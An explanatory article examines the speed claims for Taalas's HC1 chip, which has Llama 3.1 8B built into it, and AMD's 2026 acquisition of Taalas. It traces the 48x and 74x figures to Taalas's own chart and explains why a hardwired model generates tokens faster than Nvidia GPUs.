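# How much faster than Nvidia GPUs are Taalas chips? The speed figures reported in 2026

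## Taalas, its HC1 chip and the AMD deal

Taalas is a Toronto company that makes chips with a single AI model permanently built into the silicon. On 6 August 2026 Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), an American chipmaker that competes with Nvidia in AI processors, agreed to buy it. News outlets covering the deal reported that Taalas's chips were 48 to 74 times faster than Nvidia's. Those figures come from a chart that Taalas published, and they describe one small language model answering one user at a time, not AI chips in general. The total work a chip does in a day, which is what a company paying for a data centre would want to know, may not increase by the same multiple.

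### The company

Ljubisa Bajic (chief executive), Lejla Bajic (chief operating officer) and Drago Ignjatovic (chief technology officer) founded Taalas in 2023. According to *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas* (2026), from the Canadian technology publication BetaKit, all three had worked at AMD and had held senior positions at Tenstorrent, another AI chip company that started in Toronto. Ljubisa Bajic co-founded Tenstorrent and was at different times its chief executive, president and chief technology officer.

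Taalas worked out of public view until 2024, when it disclosed $50 million in funding from Quiet Capital, the investor Pierre Lamond and others. In February 2026, it raised another $169 million from investors including Quiet Capital, Lamond and Fidelity, according to the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS (*AMD收购Taalas*, 2026). The Russian trade outlet ServerNews reported a total of about $219 million over three rounds (*AMD купила разработчика ИИ-ускорителей Taalas*, 2026).

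Little of that money went into the first product. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the post that introduced the chip, Bajic wrote that Taalas had spent $30 million on it with a team of 24. Bajic argues that the delay before a model answers and the cost of the machines that run it hold back the use of AI. A coding assistant can take minutes to handle a request, long enough for a programmer to lose concentration, and software agents that call a model repeatedly need replies within milliseconds. Bajic proposes "total specialization", meaning a separate chip design for each AI model. Taalas says it can turn a model it has never seen before into hardware in two months.

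BetaKit also reported that Taalas hoped to make models a thousand times more efficient than their software counterparts. This goal is unrelated to the multiples of 48 to 74, which are based on an existing chip.

### The first chip

That chip is HC1, which Taalas unveiled in February 2026. It has Llama 3.1 8B built into it, a language model that Meta released in 2024 for others to download and use. Bajic says Taalas chose the model because it is small and its open availability let the company put it into silicon with little logistical effort. He concedes that it is "clearly not on the leading edge". By the standards of late 2026 it is old, very small and far less capable than the models people use for difficult work.

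The product page of Taalas describes HC1 as a "technology demonstrator" and lists its basic specifications:

- Model: Llama 3.1 8B
- Manufacturing process: 6 nanometres, at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC
- Area: 815 square millimetres
- Transistors: 53 billion
- Server power: 2.5 kilowatts

At 815 square millimetres, the HC1 is close to the largest chip that standard equipment can print in a single exposure. Its 6-nanometre process is older than the ones TSMC uses for the Nvidia chips in the comparison, so Taalas did not get its speed from newer manufacturing.

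The headline speed is about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Taalas let outsiders try this to some extent by opening a chatbot demonstration and a beta service that let developers send requests to the chip from their own programs.

Since Llama 3.1 8B is part of the hardware, a finished HC1 cannot switch to a different model. Bajic says customers can still change the size of the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. They can also adapt the model's behaviour with low-rank adapters, small sets of extra numbers that modify a model without changing its original ones.

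### The sale to AMD

AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had reached a definitive agreement to acquire Taalas. It did not disclose the price, and the deal was still subject to regulatory approval and the usual closing conditions. AMD said it would build Taalas's technology into its own line of AI processors.

The announcement gives no speed multiple. The closest it comes is a reference to "breakthrough inference performance and efficiency", with no number and no mention of Nvidia. The multiples in the coverage came from other sources. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), for example, gives a figure of 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200 and attributes it to a statement Taalas made in February. The figure was therefore Taalas's own claim, six months old by August, and AMD had not repeated it.

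AMD completed its acquisition of Taalas in November and announced this on the 17th, according to 박 (2026) in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24. The article puts the price at about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, citing the quarterly report that AMD filed the same month. Up to about $1.4 billion of this depends on certain conditions, so AMD owes at least about $1.5 billion. The Turkish technology site Webrazzi gave the same total in the headline of its 23 November article, *AMD, yapay zeka çipi girişimi Taalas'ı yaklaşık 2,9 milyar dolara satın aldı* (2026).

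Even $1.5 billion is almost seven times what investors had put into Taalas. The price is some evidence of how much AMD expects from the technology, but not of any particular speed, and AMD had other reasons to buy. Chipmakers had been competing for companies that specialise in running AI models. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license technology from Groq, which makes chips for this purpose, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, and in March 2026 it presented a chip based on that technology. AMD had hired the team of Untether AI, another Toronto startup, in 2025. SiliconANGLE counted Taalas as AMD's third AI acquisition in nine months.

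### The terms behind the speed figures

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot "Why is the sky blue?" and gets a 300-word answer.

Before the model processes the question, software splits it into tokens. English usually takes around four tokens for every three words, so the question is about six tokens long and the answer about 400. The model calculates each token of the answer using its **weights**, the numbers its developer set during training. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights, hence the "8B" in its name. **Inference** means running a trained model to produce output. HC1 does only inference, not training, and all the speed figures in the comparison with Nvidia are inference speeds.

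Inference has two phases. In **prefill**, the chip processes the prompt, here the six tokens of the question. It can process them together because they are all available from the start. In **decode**, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it.

The chip stores intermediate results for the text so far in the **KV cache**, so it doesn't have to recalculate everything from the beginning for each new token. The letters stand for "keys" and "values", the two kinds of result the cache holds. The cache grows with every token, so a long document needs a much larger one than a question about the sky. Each user's conversation also needs its own cache.

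Nvidia's chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), general-purpose processors that can run any model a customer loads onto them. The two in Taalas's comparison are the H200, from the Hopper generation, and the B200, from the later Blackwell generation. A model's weights and cache must both be held in memory. These GPUs keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (**HBM**), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. **Memory bandwidth** is the rate at which the processor can read data from that memory.

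Memory can also be on the processor chip itself. **SRAM** is fast and rewritable, but it takes up a lot of area per bit. **Mask ROM** is read-only because the factory permanently sets its contents when it makes the chip.

The memory a model needs depends on the number of its weights and their precision. Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes with 16 bits for each weight, and about 4 gigabytes with 4 bits. Storing weights with fewer bits is called **quantisation**. It rounds the weights, since 16 bits can distinguish 65,536 values and 3 bits only eight, and too much rounding makes a model's answers worse. HC1 quantises heavily, with a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, so in the speed comparison it runs a less precise copy of Llama 3.1 8B than the one Meta released. Bajic acknowledges that the chip's output is somewhat worse than the same model's on a GPU.

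**Tokens per second per user** is the speed at which one person's answer appears. At 100 tokens per second, the 400-token answer about the sky takes four seconds. At the HC1's 17,000, it takes about 0.024 seconds, which would seem instant.

Data centres, however, usually group requests from many users, and the set that a chip processes at the same time is a **batch**. **Total throughput** is the number of tokens per second that a chip or server produces for all its users together. In an invented example, one chip processes a batch of 50 requests and writes each answer at 100 tokens per second, so its total throughput is 5,000 tokens per second. A second chip takes one request at a time and writes at 1,000 tokens per second. Either could fairly be advertised as faster, because the second chip writes each answer ten times as fast once it starts, but the first produces five times as much text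 in total.

Taalas's chart gives tokens per second per user. Its caption labels the test **1k/1k**, meaning about 1,000 tokens of prompt and about 1,000 tokens of answer, which is much longer than the exchange about the sky.

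## Where the figures 48 and 74 come from

Taalas published its speed chart in February 2026, in Bajic's post introducing HC1, and put it on its product page. The chart shows how many tokens per second each of six chips generates for one user of Llama 3.1 8B. Dividing HC1's speed by that of Nvidia's B200 gives 48, and dividing it by that of the older H200 gives 74.

Much of the later confusion arose because writers repeated one of these multiples without naming the GPU, or named the wrong one.

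### The six bars

Taalas released the chart as an image. The text around it contains only one speed, a rounded 17,000 tokens per second for HC1, so the more exact values come from outlets that reported on the chip.

Besides the two Nvidia GPUs, Taalas compared HC1 with processors from Groq, SambaNova and Cerebras, three companies that specialise in AI hardware. These processors rely heavily on SRAM, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). Cerebras's processor takes up an entire silicon wafer, the disc that a factory normally cuts into many separate chips.

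According to the caption, Taalas tested HC1 and the B200 itself and took the figures for Groq, SambaNova and Cerebras from Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models and the services that run them. The caption's wording for the H200, "Nvidia Baseline (H200), B200 measured by Taalas", could mean either that Taalas measured both GPUs or that it took the H200's speed from Nvidia and measured only the B200. In *AI inference cast in silicon*, the German technology site heise describes the H200 figure as Nvidia's own data. If so, the multiple of 74 compares Taalas's measurement of HC1 with Nvidia's figure for the H200, while the multiple of 48 compares two Taalas measurements.

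*Taalas HC1* (Werner, 2026), an article for the technology site Notebookcheck, gives 16,960 tokens per second for HC1 and 353 for the B200. Heise gives about 230 for the H200.

Reports give slightly different speeds for the other three companies, but the differences are too small to change the comparison. For Cerebras, heise gives 1,936, ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* gives 1,981, and The Kaitchup's newsletter issue *Taalas HC1* gives about 2,000. For Groq, heise gives 609 and The Kaitchup about 600. For SambaNova, heise gives 916. It credits all three of its figures to Artificial Analysis rather than Taalas's chart, so its writers may have looked them up directly and found slightly different results from the ones Taalas used.

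The last column of this table shows HC1's speed divided by the speed of each other chip.

| Chip | Tokens per second per user | Origin of the figure, according to the caption | HC1's speed as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | Taalas | – |
| Cerebras | 1,936 to about 2,000 | Artificial Analysis | 8.5 to 8.8 |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis | 18.5 |
| Groq | about 600 | Artificial Analysis | 28.3 |
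| Nvidia B200 | 353 | Taalas | 48.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 230 | Nvidia or Taalas | 73.7 |

Taalas also gave The Next Platform a comparison of HC1 technology with the B200 on a much larger model, DeepSeek R1. The multiples of 48 and 74 are not based on results for that model.

### The divisions

Both headline figures start from the same speed for HC1:

- 16,960 ÷ 353 = 48.0, against the B200
- 16,960 ÷ 230 = 73.7, against the H200

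Outlets that reported 48 compared Taalas's HC1 with Nvidia's B200, and those that reported 74 used the same speed for HC1 but compared it with the H200. The B200 was about 1.5 times as fast as the H200 on Taalas's chart, which is why 74 is about 1.5 times 48. Since the B200 is the later GPU, 48 is the more useful figure for judging how far HC1 is ahead of newer Nvidia hardware. In both cases, "times faster" means "times as fast".

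Some outlets reported 73 instead of 74 because of rounding. If HC1 generates 17,000 tokens per second and is 73 times as fast as the H200, the H200 must generate about 233. That is close to heise's figure of around 230, and both probably describe the same bar. The ratio rounds to 73 with the H200 at 233 and to 74 with the H200 at 230, whether HC1's speed is given as 16,960 or 17,000.

People who tried Taalas's public chatbot saw somewhat lower speeds than the chart shows. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 tokens per second for typical questions. ITdaily got 15,735 for an answer of 256 words. At that speed, the HC1 would be about 45 times as fast as the B200 and 68 times as fast as the H200. These were casual trials with short questions, but they suggest that the chart's HC1 figure is roughly right.

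### What the news outlets reported

AMD's announcement in August brought the chart's figures back into the news.

The figure 48 appears in the headline shown when readers share *Devrim niteliğinde! AMD, yapay zeka modellerini silikona taşıyor*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. That headline begins "48 times faster than Nvidia!" in Turkish, and the accompanying description limits the speed advantage to certain AI models. The figure 74 appears in the headline of Gerke's *74-mal schneller als Nvidia*, an article for the German hardware site Hardwareluxx.

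The arithmetic suggests that DonanımHaber's figure refers to the B200 and Hardwareluxx's to the H200, but both headlines name only Nvidia, not the chip. Someone who read both might think that one was wrong or that Taalas had made its chip faster in the meantime. A more exact headline would be that, in Taalas's own test, HC1 ran one small model for a single user 48 times as fast as a B200.

In October, Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) used even broader wording, describing HC1 as finishing roughly 48 times faster than "Nvidia's GPUs". The figure applies to only one of the many GPUs Nvidia sells.

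#### 73 times an H200

SiliconANGLE did name the chip, the H200, and credited its figure of 73 to Taalas. However, neither the text of Bajic's February post nor that of the product page contains such a multiple. Taalas may have given the figure to journalists separately, or somebody may have calculated it from the chart.

CBINEWS also reported 73 times the speed of an H200, but it probably translated or adapted SiliconANGLE's article. Its version appeared about three and a half hours later and presents the same facts in almost the same order. These include a rise of about 1.5% in AMD's share price and the number of AMD's recent AI acquisitions.

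#### 48 times an H200

According to ServerNews, HC1 was 48 times faster than an H200. That multiple implies a GPU speed of 353 tokens per second, which is the speed Werner gives for the B200. Heise's figure and SiliconANGLE's multiple both imply that the H200 reached only about 230 in the same test. Someone probably attributed the B200 multiple to the H200 by mistake.

The mistake may have started elsewhere. ServerNews cites an article of 6 August from the technology site The Register for its description of the chip's two memory areas and for a comparison with an Nvidia system that uses Groq's technology. It does not credit The Register with the speed figure, so any connection is a guess. Alongside the figure of 48, ServerNews says that HC1 is 8.5 times faster than Cerebras's accelerators, and Nexithon Technologies later used the same two numbers. The two sites may have had a common source,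 although anyone could get both numbers from the chart. The sentence in ServerNews also wrongly dates Taalas's announcement to February of the previous year.

#### 28 times a B200

ITdaily's headline gives a lower multiple, 28 times a B200. Like Werner, ITdaily reports 16,960 tokens per second for HC1, but it reports 594 for the B200 instead of 353. Dividing 16,960 by 594 gives 28.6, which ITdaily apparently rounded down.

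The figure of 594 may belong to Groq, which other reports put at 600 to 609 tokens per second. ITdaily's Cerebras figure makes this more plausible, because it differs from heise's by a little over 2%, about as much as 594 differs from heise's figure for Groq. These differences would make sense if ITdaily took both numbers from Taalas's chart and heise took its numbers from Artificial Analysis on another day. ITdaily would then have misread only the name under one bar.

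But Intelligibberish's *Taalas HC1* (2026), published on 25 February, also describes HC1 as 28 times faster than a B200. One site may have copied the other, or both may have relied on a third source that contained the error. Or somebody may have measured a B200 at 594 tokens per second under different conditions. ITdaily notes that the B200 is faster in some scenarios than its figures suggest, but it attributes those figures to Taalas, and Werner also attributes the B200 speed of 353 to Taalas. The value in the chart is therefore probably 353, and 594 probably comes from a misread label.

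#### "Thousands of times" faster

The largest claim appeared in South Korea. In the iNews24 article *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*, 권 (2026) reported that Taalas had said its chips could produce results thousands of times faster than existing GPUs.

Nothing in the chart supports this. If HC1 were even 1,000 times as fast as a GPU, that GPU would generate only 17 tokens per second. The slower of the two Nvidia chips in the chart generates more than 13 times as many.

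권 cites the American business channel CNBC and other foreign media for the acquisition news, but does not say which of them, if any, reported the multiple. Slashdot's brief summary, *AMD Buys AI Chip Startup Taalas That Hardwires AI Models*, gives no number and mentions only "significantly faster output" than traditional GPUs.

Taalas has made other statements that a writer could have mistaken for a speed claim. In his February post, Bajic wrote that reaching memory outside a chip is "thousands of times slower" than reaching memory on it. Memory access is only one step in the chip's work, and the time for a complete answer does not shrink by the same factor. The company also aims for a thousandfold gain in efficiency. Either statement could have led to the Korean report, but there is no direct evidence for this.

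### Why Taalas claimed "nearly 10X"

Taalas's own headline claim was much smaller than any of these. Bajic wrote that HC1 was "nearly 10X faster than the current state of the art". He did not name the other product in that sentence, but Cerebras has the fastest rival chip in the chart, and CNX Software and Werner both took the comparison to be with Cerebras.

In the chart, HC1 is 8.5 to 8.8 times as fast as Cerebras, so "nearly 10X" is generous rounding. HC1 would need to generate about 19,800 tokens per second to be ten times as fast as Cerebras, which generates 1,981. Some coverage rounded the claim up further. CNX Software wrote "about 10x", and Werner reported ten times the performance. heise was closer to the chart, saying that Cerebras reached about a ninth of HC1's speed.

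Cerebras's processor was already more than eight times as fast as an H200 on this model, and HC1 was more than eight times as fast as Cerebras's processor. Multiplying these two ratios gives the figure of 74. Before HC1 existed, customers who needed very fast answers could therefore have had a large part of the improvement by using Cerebras instead of Nvidia.

The multiples also don't show how short some of the waits already were. At the speeds in the chart, a 1,000-token answer (about 750 words) takes 4.3 seconds on an H200, 2.8 seconds on a B200, about half a second on Cerebras's processor and 0.06 seconds on HC1. A reader would notice the difference between a GPU and either of the faster chips, but would gain less than half a second by moving from Cerebras to HC1. For a software agent that calls the model 500 times in a row, with answers of this length, the same move would save almost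 four minutes.

In the same sentence, Bajic also claims ten times lower power, which on the same reading refers to Cerebras. SiliconANGLE applied that claim to the H200 when it reported that HC1 was 73 times as fast "at one-tenth the power". It combined the speed advantage over the H200 with what was probably the power advantage over Cerebras.

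## Why a chip with a built-in model writes quickly

An Nvidia GPU and HC1 both have to use nearly all of the eight billion weights in Llama 3.1 8B to generate each token. The GPU has to read them from HBM every time. HC1 stores them in the circuits that do the arithmetic, so it moves far less data. This difference accounts for most of the speed gap on Taalas's chart.

### One token on a GPU

Suppose a chatbot running on an H200 has begun its answer to "Why is the sky blue?" with the words "The sky looks blue because". To produce the next token, the GPU goes through these steps:

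1. It looks up the latest token, "because", in a table and gets a list of 4,096 numbers that represents it.
2. It reads the weights of the model's first layer from HBM, multiplies the numbers by those weights and adds up the products. In the same layer it reads the KV cache, which brings in the earlier words, and adds an entry for "because".
3. It does the same for the other 31 layers, each of which has its own weights.
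4. It uses a final set of weights to calculate a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, and software picks one with a high score, such as "sunlight".

Then the cycle starts again with "sunlight". The GPU can't keep the weights on the processor between cycles because they don't fit. The H200's main on-chip cache holds about 50 megabytes, while the model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, more than 300 times as much.

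Reading the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of about 16 billion operations. Nvidia rates the H200 at almost 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at full speed the arithmetic would take about 16 microseconds. Nvidia lists the H200's memory bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes per second, so reading the 16 gigabytes of weights takes 3.3 milliseconds. With only one user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. CNX Software describes memory bandwidth as the usual bottleneck for large language models.

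This puts an upper limit on the speed of a single answer:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The table applies the formula to both GPUs, with 16 gigabytes read per token and the bandwidths that Nvidia specifies.

| GPU | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Upper limit (tokens per second) | Speed on Taalas's chart (tokens per second) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
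| H200 | 4.8 | 300 | about 230 | 77% |
| B200 | 8 | 500 | 353 | 71% |

Some shortfall is normal because memory rarely delivers its full rated speed and a GPU loses a little time between operations. The KV cache accounts for very little of the shortfall in this test. Llama 3.1 8B stores about 131 kilobytes per token, so halfway through the answer, at 1,500 tokens, the GPU reads about 0.2 gigabytes of cache on top of the 16 gigabytes of weights.

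The two GPU speeds on the chart are therefore plausible for the 16-bit model, and they don't suggest that Taalas set up the B200 to perform unusually badly. Storing the weights with fewer bits would raise the limit, and so would speculative decoding, in which a smaller model predicts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Batching lets many users share each reading of the weights, but it doesn't make any one answer faster.

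### The same token on HC1

HC1 has no HBM. Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that the chip combines two kinds of circuit, which the company calls a mask ROM recall fabric and an SRAM recall fabric. The ROM part stores the weights and does the multiplication that uses them. The SRAM part holds data that changes, such as the KV cache and any adapters a customer adds.

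When HC1 processes "because", the 4,096 numbers go to the circuits that contain the first layer's weights. Since the weights are already there, only the numbers and the cache entries have to move. The results go on to the second layer, and so on through the 32nd. HC1 then picks a token and starts again. At 16,960 tokens per second, each cycle takes about 59 microseconds, or less than two microseconds per layer.

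A conventional chip would need a memory bandwidth of about 271 terabytes per second to read 16 gigabytes of weights in 59 microseconds. That is 34 times the bandwidth of a B200 and 57 times that of an H200. The chart shows higher multiples, 48 and 74, because the GPUs did not reach their limits in the test. HC1's weights are smaller, at 3 or 6 bits each, and a conventional chip with the same compressed copy of the model would need only 50 to 100 terabytes per second, which is still far more than any single Nvidia GPU in the comparison has.

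HC1 is faster than an H200 because the H200 can't get the weights to its arithmetic units quickly enough, not because HC1 has more arithmetic power. On paper, an H200 could do the arithmetic for one token in 16 microseconds, about a quarter of the time HC1 takes for the whole cycle.

Fixed circuits also avoid some of the work a programmable chip has to do, such as fetching instructions and working out where in memory the next numbers are. Harold's *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference* lists the removal of much of this control machinery and the removal of HBM among the gains. Taalas has not said how much each contributes. In a February 2026 interview with Cherney for Reuters, Bajic said only that the hardwiring was "partly what gives us the speed".

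#### Why not put the weights in SRAM?

Cerebras and Groq also avoid HBM for the weights, by keeping them in SRAM on the processor. This removes most of the delay and is the main reason their chips beat Nvidia's on the chart. But one SRAM cell, which stores a single bit, can need six transistors, according to *Lookup-table Multiplier Using ROM/Tie-off Cells* (2025), which describes a general circuit technique. At that rate, storing eight billion 3-bit weights would take 144 billion transistors, and HC1 has 53 billion in total.

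A mask ROM cell is much smaller because nobody needs to rewrite it. *ROM* (2021), a set of lecture slides from the Milwaukee School of Engineering, describes the ordinary kind. Each cell has one transistor and stores one bit, whose value depends on whether the transistor connects to a particular wire. With these cells, the same weights would need 24 billion transistors. They would fit on HC1 but leave limited room for the SRAM and the arithmetic. Taalas says it has done considerably better.

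#### How adapters work with fixed weights

Low-rank adapters add a small correction to the results of the fixed weights. One of the smaller weight tables in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If *W* is this table and *x* is the incoming list of numbers, the unmodified model calculates *Wx*. With an adapter, it calculates

*Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

where *A* and *B* are two narrow tables that someone has trained for a particular purpose. If *A* has 16 rows and *B* has 16 columns, they contain about 131,000 numbers between them, less than 1% as many as *W*. HC1 can do the large multiplication in ROM, do the two small ones with numbers from SRAM, and add the results.

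This is enough to teach a model a company's preferred tone or the format of its reports. It is a poor way to add a large amount of knowledge, and it can't turn an 8-billion-weight model into a much more capable one.

### The claim of four bits in one transistor

Bajic told The Next Platform that the ROM part of the chip can store four bits and do the related multiplication "with a single transistor". He called the method a clever trick that the company did not want to publicise, and said it was fully digital. A fully digital method cannot represent numbers by the strength of an electric current, which is one familiar way to make a single component both store and multiply. Analogue circuits that work this way can be very compact, but electrical noise makes their results less exact.

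If the claim is right, eight billion weights need as few as eight billion transistors. They would need more if each 6-bit weight takes up two cells. Either way, most of HC1's 53 billion transistors would be left for SRAM, addition and everything else.

The multiplication is harder to explain than the storage. Even a small conventional multiplier takes dozens of transistors, so eight billion of them would not fit on the chip. People who have discussed Taalas's patent filings online suggest that the transistor may select a result that another circuit has already calculated, instead of multiplying.

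A 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. If the incoming number is 5, a shared circuit multiplies it by each of those values and puts the products on 16 wires. A weight of 3 then needs only a transistor connected to the wire that carries 15, and a weight of 7 needs one connected to the wire that carries 35. The choice of wire also stores the weight's four bits.

The saving could be very large because many weights use the same incoming number. In the biggest tables inside Llama 3.1 8B's layers, a single number can be multiplied by 14,336 weights. This method would replace those 14,336 multiplications with 16. Chip designers already know the idea of sharing stored results. *Lookup-table Multiplier Using ROM/Tie-off Cells* describes a version in which several multipliers share one memory array, so each doesn't need its own.

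Taalas has not confirmed this explanation. Bajic's claim also doesn't quite match his description of HC1, whose basic number format has three bits rather than four. Perhaps a cell can hold up to four bits and HC1 uses only three, or perhaps he was describing the technology in general.

XPU.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency*, an analysis that relies partly on inference, proposes that the ROM stores each weight's position in a lookup table, called a codebook, instead of the weight itself. In its example, the ROM holds 1,000 8-bit positions, each pointing to one of 256 16-bit values. This would fit well with the shared multiplication, because the shared circuit could multiply each incoming number by the codebook values.

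Taalas has not disclosed other basic facts, including how much SRAM HC1 has and how much of the chip's area the weights occupy. According to ServerNews, The Register was still reporting in August 2026 that the company did not disclose how its chips worked. Outsiders have to rely mostly on what Taalas has told journalists about the design.

### Changing two layers for each model

A factory builds a chip from the bottom up, starting with the transistors and then adding many layers of metal wiring to connect them. Most layers need their own mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. The factory shines light through or off the mask to print the pattern on the silicon. A complete set of masks for an advanced chip is expensive.

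If each weight depends only on which wire a transistor connects to, the transistors can be the same for every model, and only the wiring has to change. Taalas uses this in production. Cherney reports that the company first has a nearly complete chip made, with roughly 100 layers, and then customises two of the metal layers for a particular model. ServeTheHome's *AMD to Acquire Taalas for Model Specific AI Inference Chips* adds that, according to Taalas, the masks for those two layers can change the dimensions of the model's tables. So the base design can serve models of somewhat different shapes, as long as they fit on the chip.

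The industry site AnySilicon compares this to a structured ASIC, an older type of custom chip in which the manufacturer keeps most of the design standard and changes selected layers for each customer. Taalas adapted the approach to the weights of a language model and designed a base for the purpose. Bajic, who called the effort a throwback to the 1970s, told The Next Platform that the company's engineers drew much of the base by hand, transistor by transistor.

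Reports differ on what happens in the two months that Taalas says it needs for a new model:

- Bajic counts from the moment Taalas receives a new model to its realisation in hardware.
- The Next Platform counts from the model's weights to finished cards that customers can install and run.
- Cherney applies the two months to TSMC's work of completing the customised chip.
- SiliconANGLE applies them to "tape-out", the stage at which designers finish a design and send it to the factory.

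These two-month figures can't all cover the same steps. If the factory alone needs two months, the total must be longer, because the model has to be prepared beforehand and the cards tested and assembled afterwards. XPU.pub puts the mask programming at less than three months.

Cherney compares TSMC's two months for a Taalas chip with about six for an AI processor such as Nvidia's Blackwell. The comparison is reasonable for a customer waiting for a new model, but the two periods probably start at different points. A factory can make Taalas's standard layers in advance and store the unfinished chips, while the six months for Blackwell presumably cover the whole process.

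The first real test of the two-month claim is how long Taalas takes to put a second model on the same base design as HC1. HC1 appeared about a year and a half after Llama 3.1, but that interval doesn't test the claim because Taalas also had to develop the base design.

### How much text fits on the chip

HC1 has no HBM, so it has to keep the whole KV cache in SRAM, unless it uses slower memory elsewhere that Taalas has not described. Han (2024) points out in *Accelerating Large Language Models and Generative AI* that a long enough conversation uses up the memory available for the cache.

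Llama 3.1 8B adds 65,536 numbers to the cache for every token, or 131 kilobytes if each number has 16 bits. By the end of the 1k/1k test, the cache holds 2,000 tokens and takes up about 262 megabytes. Storing this at six transistors per bit would take almost 13 billion transistors, nearly a quarter of HC1's total.

The published transistor count also gives a rough upper limit on how much text the chip can hold in its cache. If the weights take up only eight billion transistors and the other 45 billion are all SRAM, the chip can store about 0.94 gigabytes, enough for around 7,000 tokens, or a little over 5,000 words. The real limit must be lower because the chip also needs transistors for addition and control. However, Taalas could roughly double the amount of text by storing the cache with 8 bits per number.

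Meta designed Llama 3.1 8B to handle up to 128,000 tokens, the length of a full novel. The cache for that much text takes up about 17 gigabytes. An H200 can easily hold it in its 141 gigabytes of HBM, but would write more slowly because it would have to read more cache than weights for each token. The cache would be many times too large for HC1. The slower H200 may therefore be able to summarize a long contract that HC1 can't.

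Bajic gives no maximum for the configurable context window. CNX Software asked the public chatbot for a 100-page book and got a 14-chapter outline of about 1,000 tokens in 0.064 seconds. This doesn't show what the limit is, since small models often give short answers to such requests on any hardware. But a full 100-page book, at perhaps 40,000 tokens, would probably not have fitted in the window.

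Adapters use the same SRAM. A set of adapters for every large table in the model's layers, with the dimensions in the earlier example, would take up about 84 megabytes at 16 bits per number, as much as the cache for 640 tokens. If HC1 keeps several users' conversations on the chip at once, those conversations also have to share the space.

### Replacing the model means replacing the chip

When a better model comes out, the owner of an HC1 has to buy another chip to run it, while a GPU owner can just load the new weights. ServeTheHome points out that the same applies to a whole rack of machines built around one model, and considers the approach best suited to stable, high-volume work.

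XPU.pub's analysis suggests that the chips may be less rigid than this. If the codebook is in rewritable memory, Taalas could load new values when the chip starts up. The analysis also describes a "layer map", a set of switch positions that determines how the standard blocks connect. A chip could then run later versions of the model it was made for, according to the analysis, such as minor updates between major releases.

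That seems optimistic for the codebook alone. Changing one codebook entry alters every weight that points to it, perhaps millions at once, whereas further training usually changes each weight by a different amount. Adapters could partly compensate for this.

Whether a fixed model is a serious drawback depends on how long people want to keep using it. The Next Platform argues that the time between major releases is getting longer and that users become attached to particular models. ServeTheHome cites gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models that people still used in August 2026 although newer models of similar size had overtaken them. A company that has built a reliable product around a model may have little reason to switch models.

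The case is weaker for the most capable models, because developers replace them quickly. Harold suggests that AMD may have been buying the process of turning a model into silicon in two months, more than HC1 itself. Even at that speed, if a developer releases a new model every six months, a chip made for each one will be up to date for only four months.

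## The test behind the figures

Taalas says in the caption to its chart that the test used Llama 3.1 8B, with about 1,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer. The caption doesn't mention how many bits per weight the Nvidia GPUs used or what software ran on them. These omissions matter because HC1's lead over a B200 could be well below 48 times with other settings.

### A small model from 2024

Meta released Llama 3.1 8B on 23 July 2024, so the model was 19 months old when Taalas published the chart and 28 months old when AMD completed the purchase. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, ranked an 8-bit version last of 42 models on tax questions and 37th of 38 on a set of maths problems. The model did better on questions about court cases, ranking 21st of 55. According to heise, a compressed copy runs, though very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a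 credit card.

Open models in use in late 2026 are often much larger than Llama 3.1 8B. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) uses five models with 80 billion to 2.8 trillion weights, 10 to 350 times as many. SemiAnalysis, a research company, compares the B200 and H200 on versions of Kimi, a model with a trillion weights. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so the work per token grows less than the total size.

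The small model helps HC1 because it fits on one chip. It also puts the GPUs at a disadvantage, because they run small models inefficiently. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who work at Exstill, a startup designing a rival chip, tested seven models on Nvidia's B300. This later GPU has the same memory bandwidth as the B200. The smallest model had a sixteenth as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B but generated tokens only about three times as fast. For one user, each token took roughly 1.1 milliseconds plus 0.17 milliseconds for every gigabyte of weights. The fixed 1.1 milliseconds makes up more than a quarter of the B300's time per token on Llama 3.1 8B, and would be a smaller share on a larger model.

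### A thousand tokens in, a thousand out

The 1k/1k test is short enough for both kinds of chip, and a longer text would slow a GPU only gradually. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) calculates that the KV cache of Llama 3 8B, which has the same layout as that of Llama 3.1 8B, takes up 537 megabytes at about 4,000 tokens. This adds only 3% to what the GPU reads for each token. At 128,000 tokens, the cache is larger than the weights, and the H200's upper limit falls from 300 tokens per second to about 145.

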